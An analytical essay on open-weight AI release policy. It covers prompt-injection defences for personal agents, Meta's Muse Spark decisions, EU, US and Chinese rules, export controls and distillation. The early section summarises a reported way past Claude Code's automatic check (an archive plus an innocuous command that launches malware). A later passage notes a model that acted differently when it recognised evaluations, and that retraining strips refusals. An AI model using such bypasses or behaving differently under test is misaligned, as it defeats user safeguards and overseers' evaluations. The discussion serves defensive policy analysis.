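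Unsloth's copy of the Glimmer card recommends asking a person to confirm irreversible actions. This works badly if the agent asks too often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's programming agent, which regularly asked for approval. At one point Anthropic's contractor replaced a request with an obviously dangerous one, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, but ordinary users also approve 97% of requests.

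The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work, so people do seem to think about decisions when they are asked to make them less often. A personal agent might therefore ask only before it spends money, deletes something or writes to a new person. Meta designed Muse similarly, with permission that can cover a single purchase or a limited period.

Anthropic has replaced most approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models with the check on. Only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the models' resistance comes mostly from their training. OpenAI's comparable check made more difference, reducing the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 6%.

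A test in which 720 attacks failed can't rule out a different attack that works. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published these results, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack that he says gets past the check 80% of the time. Willison (2026) explains in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that it tricks the agent into unpacking an archive and running a harmless-looking command, which then starts a malicious program from the archive. In a few cases, the check blocked the agent's efforts to stop that program.

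A stricter method separates reading from acting. One model reads the pharmacy's email but has no tools and can return only a price and a delivery date. A second model, which never sees the email, uses those two values to decide what to do. The hidden sentence about prescription.pdf can't reach the model that sends files. But the attacker can still lie about the price, and the agent can't handle a legitimate request for something unexpected, such as a missing form.

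*SecureClaw* (2026) reports the strongest results for limits enforced outside the model. None of 2,000 attacks succeeded against any of five models, including the small open-weight Qwen3-8B, and the agents completed 84–94% of their tasks. Without the limits, attacks on three of the models succeeded between 50% and 85% of the time, and the agents completed at most 31% of their tasks. The developers ran these tests themselves, using an existing set of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt have broken other defences that were once reported to stop every attack.

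| Defence | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | Testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands | Constant interruptions |
| Anthropic's automatic check | Blocked 89% of the same commands; one later attack reportedly works 80% of the time | A little extra computing |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 2,000 attacks succeeded on each of five models | 6–16% of tasks not completed |
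| OpenAI's Lockdown Mode | No published rate | Fewer features |

### Whether deep access is a reason to release models

An agent's deep access to someone's private life isn't a strong security reason to release or withhold a model. The best closed models resist prompt injection better than the models people can run at home, and their providers can fix them. That is a good reason not to let Glimmer read every email and send messages unsupervised, but a weak reason for Meta to withhold it, because people who want a local agent would use another open model. Attacks succeeded more often against Qwen3.6-27B, which was already available, than against Glimmer, so some people who run local agents may be safer because Meta released Glimmer.

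Most of the danger also falls on the person who chose to run the agent, unlike the danger from a model that helps criminals attack hospitals. But other people face some risk too. Dziemian and colleagues mention research on malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent, and an agent with access to its owner's address book could forward them to everyone in it. If millions of people ran the same outdated model, the instructions could spread widely before enough of them installed a fix.

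That possibility gives developers a reason to test and train open models against injection especially thoroughly before release, since they can't fix the copies afterwards. But the same message could also spread through agents that use a closed model, until the provider noticed and stopped it. The woman with epilepsy would reduce her risk more by removing her agent's ability to forward files than by choosing between open and closed weights.

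## Who decides on release, and by what rules

The company that trained a model usually decides whether to publish its weights and judges the risk by criteria it wrote itself. In 2026, Meta first kept Muse Spark closed and then released a version of it. Governments can influence such decisions, but they mostly have to act before the weights are public.

### How Muse Spark became an open model

By July 2025, Meta had stopped treating open release as automatic. Zuckerberg wrote that month that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Before Muse Spark appeared, MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* described a plan to keep new models closed at first, partly to manage safety risks and partly to protect their specifications, and to release open versions later.

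Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026, and Zuckerberg said the Muse family would also include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Later that month Meta published the safety report in which it judged the model likely "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards. That rating may have influenced the decision to keep the weights private, but Meta doesn't say so in the report's risk summary. There it gives the rating as the reason for the safeguards it added before putting the model into its chatbot, Meta AI. The plan for closed launches also had a commercial motive, so the biological tests were probably not the only reason for keeping the weights private.

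On 10 August Meta promised to publish the weights of version 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg presented open models as a way to challenge Chinese developers. Meta published the weights on 15 October, more than nine weeks after the promise. By then it had released Muse Spark 1.3 in September without deciding whether to publish that model's weights, and had launched the stronger Muse Wonder as a closed model three days before Muse Spark Open.

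Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, cited safety and capabilities when he said "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models". Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, contrasts this with Zuckerberg's remark five weeks earlier that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. The two statements are compatible if Zuckerberg meant models that nobody outside the lab can use. But Wang's policy still lets Meta decide who may use its best model and on what terms, which is a form of the central control that Zuckerberg criticises.

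### What Meta disclosed about the change

The version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in force in April sorts models by how much they could contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards.

| Rating | What the model could do | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Could not substantially contribute to any of the listed catastrophes | Deploy it |
| High | Could substantially contribute to one if deployed | Deploy it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
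| Critical | Could make one possible that nothing else would, with no way to reduce the risk in the planned use, or could contribute to one while still in development | Restrict access to the weights, and continue only if safeguards bring the risk down |

The framework considers only catastrophes that people could not already cause with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Because this baseline excludes such AI, Meta can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one, and risk that builds up gradually over successive releases still counts in full.

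The safeguards Meta relied on in April included refusals and monitoring. A model with published weights can still be trained to refuse requests, but Meta can't monitor the copies other people run. In October, Meta reported that it had given Muse Spark Open additional safety training, that tests showed strong safeguards, and that the model met the company's thresholds for release.

The announcement doesn't explain how stronger refusals make up for the loss of monitoring, give the model's rating before safeguards, or say whether testers tried to remove the refusals by retraining. The last omission matters because tampering defeated the refusals of every model that Hossain and colleagues tested, and Meta's PyTorch team published retraining tools for Muse Spark Open on the day of its release. The framework says tests should account for how a model will be deployed and how its capabilities might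 be enhanced. For an open model, that ought to include retraining it the way a skilled attacker would, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would follow soon. A short wait does little harm with a closed model, because the company can still act on criticism after release. But outside experts should see the full evidence on an open model before the weights come out, while their objections can still change the decision. The October announcement also cites a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a different name from the April framework's, so the thresholds the model met may differ from April's.

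Tests can mislead even a careful company if a model behaves differently when it recognises them. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that the April model recognised tests more often than any other it had examined. Meta's follow-up found that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities. That is fairly reassuring about the April launch, but test results matter more when a release can't be reversed.

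### The board's role

Under the April framework, Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk approves each model, and the board oversees compliance in general terms. In his August essay for Meta, Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone. He said the company was giving its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. He encouraged other developers to do the same and suggested an industry-wide version.

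This would be an improvement, because the people under pressure to launch a model would no longer write the standard it has to meet. But Zuckerberg doesn't say whether the board can block a release, or whether it would review models before release. A later review can improve decisions about future models, but it can't protect anyone from weights that are already public. The October announcement doesn't mention the board.

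Zuckerberg also controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he could vote out directors who repeatedly opposed him. An industry body would not depend on one founder, but it would have conflicts of interest if its funders competed with the developers it judged.

### What the licence restricts

Meta published Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few conditions, but wrote its own licence for the much larger Muse Spark Open. Under the main terms Riley reports, developers may adapt the model and build it into their own software for free. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Products built on the model must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the licence forbids military and critical infrastructure uses.

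The revenue limit protects Meta's business more than the public. It lets small hosts compete freely but gives Meta some control over large ones, which somewhat weakens the argument that open models free customers from dependence on the developer. Meta can enforce the limit because large hosts are easy to find and sue, but it is far less able to enforce its terms against a criminal who runs the model in private.

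If the ban on critical infrastructure covers security work, it would bar a water company from using the model to look for flaws in its own control systems, while an attacker would ignore the licence. The company could instead use GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published under the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions.

### Thresholds and delays

Meta's decisions suggest three possible rules. A developer could publish only models below a fixed level of danger, publish every model after a fixed delay, or publish every model except its current best. Suppose a developer launches a stronger model every six months, and the third model is the first that could help a novice do serious harm.

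| Rule | What happens to the third model |
|---|---|
| Danger threshold | It stays closed until defences improve |
| Delay of nine months | The developer publishes it nine months after launch |
| Only the best model stays closed | The developer publishes it when the fourth arrives, after six months |

Wang's statement is closest to the third rule, although Meta says it also applies a threshold. Under the third rule alone, a developer that starts launching models every three months instead of every six would publish the dangerous model three months sooner, even though defenders would be no better prepared.

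A delay of a few months helps software makers much more than vaccine developers. An AI developer could therefore delay release to address hacking risks, set a limit on biology capabilities, and publish a model's weights only once the delay has passed and the model is below the limit. The limit would need to allow for errors in testing and for skills that retraining might add.

Meta released Muse Spark Open about ten weeks after the closed launch of version 1.2. Meta has not said that it chose this interval to give defenders time, and the additional safety training may account for much of it. A delay is more useful if the developer announces it in advance, because hospitals and software companies can plan around it.

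### Vetted users and early access for defenders

A developer can also give some people access before others, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and Z.ai did more briefly with GLM-5.3. Meta's framework distinguishes internal, limited and controlled deployment from a closed or open release to everyone.

Giving vetted users access to a hosted model is safer than sending them the weights. Suppose a developer gives the weights to 50 organisations, and each has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Hosting avoids most of this risk, but researchers may not be able to examine or retrain the model through a hosted service. They could do that work at the developer's premises or on a machine from which nobody can copy the weights.

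Vetting also reintroduces the gatekeeping that supporters of open release object to. A large bank can show that it has a security team, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no employer to vouch for them. A developer that runs the vetting alone could favour its customers over its critics. An independent body could instead choose the users and reserve places for volunteers and for organisations outside the developer's country.

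Zuckerberg proposes giving governments access even earlier, while a model is still in training. Leading labs would share checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) and technical staff with the American government, so officials could find and repair flaws in critical systems before the model's release. He prefers this to making every model wait for a formal review.

His plan would help with flaws that an unfinished model can already find. If training takes four months and the government receives a checkpoint after three, it would gain at least a month. But a checkpoint may lack skills that the final rounds of training add, especially the ability to carry out long attacks, so officials could miss the most serious weaknesses. They would also have to get the fixes installed.

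Zuckerberg's plan leaves the release decision with the company. He says the government would both use and review the checkpoints, but he gives it no power to stop a model's release. He also proposes this access as a safeguard against imbalances of power, though it would give one government new hacking tools before its citizens or other countries had them. Independent oversight of how officials use the checkpoints would reduce that danger, and allied governments might reasonably ask for access too.

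### The European Union's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act has no general ban on publishing weights, but it places duties on anyone who provides a general-purpose model in Europe. Article 53 exempts providers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for the EU's AI Office or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

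To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a genuinely free licence. The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that a licence can't exclude commercial use or set user thresholds. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also rule out licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses.

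The exemption does not apply if a model poses systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities are advanced enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that level. Whatever the licence, providers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

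Training computation is roughly 6 × active weights × training tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 104 billion active weights, would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, and Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion, after about 40 trillion. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, so the largest open models probably exceed the threshold, and Muse Spark Open may be close to it.

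The exemption ends there because letting anyone examine a model's weights and documentation reduces regulators' need for private paperwork but doesn't prevent misuse. The Act's introductory text says that measures to ensure compliance may be harder to carry out after an open release. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but the order would not affect copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

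Constantin argues that the exemption is built around the kind of split Meta made, with a weaker model open and the strongest closed. That describes the Act's general incentive well, but Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify, even if it falls below the systemic-risk threshold, because its licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement. Glimmer, which has an Apache licence, is a much better candidate.

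Constantin reports that the European Commission can fine a provider 3% of its global turnover, or $6 billion for a company with $200 billion in sales. Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for meeting these duties, but the law still applies to it. The AI Act is weaker against people who modify models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation, and removing a model's refusals takes far less than that.

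### American policy

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favours open models but leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer. It describes open models as useful to start-ups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and says they could become global standards that reflect American values. To encourage them, it recommends giving academics and start-ups easier access to computing power and helping small businesses adopt the models. The plan also asks CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, though an evaluation does not by itself stop a release.

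In 2026, Zuckerberg proposed that the government ease restrictions on training data, which he says put American open models at a disadvantage. Hedlin wants the government to pay for more releases, and Gold wants it to require companies to publish any model they sell to the public.

Anthropic circulated a draft AI bill in Congress that would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This standard would suit closed models better than open ones. A court can order a developer to shut down a closed model that proves dangerous in use, but the government would have to prove its case against an open model before release, when nobody has seen how the public would use it.

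### China's position

China's government also supports open models. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, encourages international open-source communities and the sharing of technology. Chinese companies also promote open models to foreign customers. Constantin reports that Alibaba's chairman said in Turin in October 2026 that open source was Europe's only route to independence. Alibaba publishes Qwen and sells cloud services, so it would benefit if Europeans agreed.

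China's main rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Providers must control the content their services produce, and if a service could influence public opinion, its provider must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. These rules do little to stop a company from publishing weights for people abroad. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 states that flaws in an open model can spread to products built on it and that criminals can misuse such models, but the framework is guidance and doesn't require developers to obtain a licence.

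Chinese developers could still become more cautious. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 and worked with Concordia AI on a risk framework for open-weight models. Companies that now publish weights to win customers may also keep more models closed once they have those customers, as Meta has done.

### What export controls can reach

American export controls require a licence to send certain goods and technology abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended them to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Perkins Coie explained at the time that open-weight models were exempt. Export law generally does not cover information that is already public. Under the rule, a company therefore needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign partner, but not to publish them worldwide. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

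On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible way around their cybersecurity safeguards. Lawfare calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality immediately, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government had told the company in a private letter that it needed a licence, a procedure that requires no public rule. Harvard Law Review points out that it's unsettled whether sending an answer to a foreign user counts as exporting anything.

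Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points.

| What the government tries to control | What it can achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that are still private | Keep them from foreign buyers | Publishing them may put them beyond the law |
| Use of a hosted closed model | Have the provider cut users off | Nationality is hard to check, and the legal basis is uncertain |
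| Published weights | Very little | Copies already exist in many countries |
| Sales of advanced chips | Slow the training of future models | Existing models keep working |
| Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Close a way around the limits on sales | Customers can hide who they are or use other chips |

The last row became a priority in late 2026. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Since 19 November, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule doesn't restrict anyone's use of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it may delay that model's successors.

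The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If releases came every 12 months instead of every 6, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, so the company would fall about three months further behind, other things being equal. Defenders would gain most of that time only if other developers of open models slowed down too.

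Just Security accepts that controls may gain time but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open releases and the people who adapt them have spread innovation around the world. This is a good argument against using controls to secure permanent American dominance. It is a weaker argument against using them to give defenders a few more months, though a government that does this should also help defenders use the time.

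### The dispute over distillation

A developer that can't get enough chips can save computing power through distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, collecting a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000. The provider can limit suspicious accounts, but it has trouble telling distillation from heavy ordinary use, especially when the developer spreads its questions over many accounts.

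In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Both have lobbied the government for help against it, according to Ars Technica. Chinese officials reportedly defended it to their American counterparts as a standard technique.

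Zuckerberg largely takes the Chinese side on this question. He argues that people should be free to learn "from anything you can observe" and that American open models can't lead if the law restricts distillation. AI companies trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, which makes it awkward for them to object when others learn from their output. But a customer who agreed to terms of service is in a different position from someone who read a public web page. Meta also has an interest in the outcome, because weaker limits would help it catch up with its rivals.

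People also disagree about how much distillation matters. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes an American official who says Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, open models should fall further behind once closed providers get better at blocking distillation. That effect would be hard to separate from the effects of the chip rule, which began at about the same time.

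Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer prevent distillation of that model, because no provider can limit how many questions people put to a downloaded copy. Anyone with a copy can also see the probability the model gave to every possible next token, and a smaller model learns more from these probabilities than from the finished answer. Developers that want to prevent distillation of their best models therefore have a commercial reason, apart from safety, to keep them closed.

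### Whether restraint by one country works

The most serious objection to restricting releases in one country is that people can use models from another. If American developers hold back their models, criminals would be just as well equipped with Chinese ones, and American companies would lose customers and influence. Chinese developers' large share of open-model use strengthens this objection.

The events of June 2026 seem to support it. The day after the order to Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as one that businesses anywhere could download and run. The next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The order can't have caused either release, since both must have taken more than two days to prepare. But it gave foreign customers a memorable reason to prefer models that the American government can't switch off. Restrictions on closed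 services can therefore make open models more attractive.

The objection's first claim, that restraint doesn't reduce misuse, is true only when the model held back is no more dangerous than those already public. If Anthropic published the weights of its best model tomorrow, attackers would gain abilities that no open model yet offers, and Chinese developers could build on it immediately. Keeping the model closed preserves defenders' head start, and each new closed model gives them another as long as closed models stay ahead of open ones.

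The other objection to restraint, that it reduces a country's influence, is stronger. A ministry or company that adopts a Chinese model may depend on its developer for the next version and may inherit its censorship. But customers can avoid this with a good American or European model, even if it isn't America's most capable, and Meta, Amazon and Mistral already publish such models. Zuckerberg opposes restricting foreign open models and wants American ones to win by being better. A country can therefore hold back its most dangerous models and still compete for users by releasing weaker ones, though its best open models may trail China's by a few months, as Amazon's Ergo does.

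This suggests that a developer could hold back a dangerous model until someone else publishes an equivalent, and then reconsider, because waiting longer would lose users without protecting many people. But the least cautious developer would then set the date for everyone. Developers would also be tempted to declare a rival's model equivalent based on public benchmarks, which often overstate the abilities of open models. An independent institute such as AISI or CAISI could make that judgement instead.

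An agreement between countries would give defenders more time than any one country could secure alone. At first, it would have to cover only the handful of companies that train the strongest open models. But their governments would need to trust one another's tests. China would also have to accept limits in the one part of the AI market where its companies lead, and it might ask for access to advanced chips in return.
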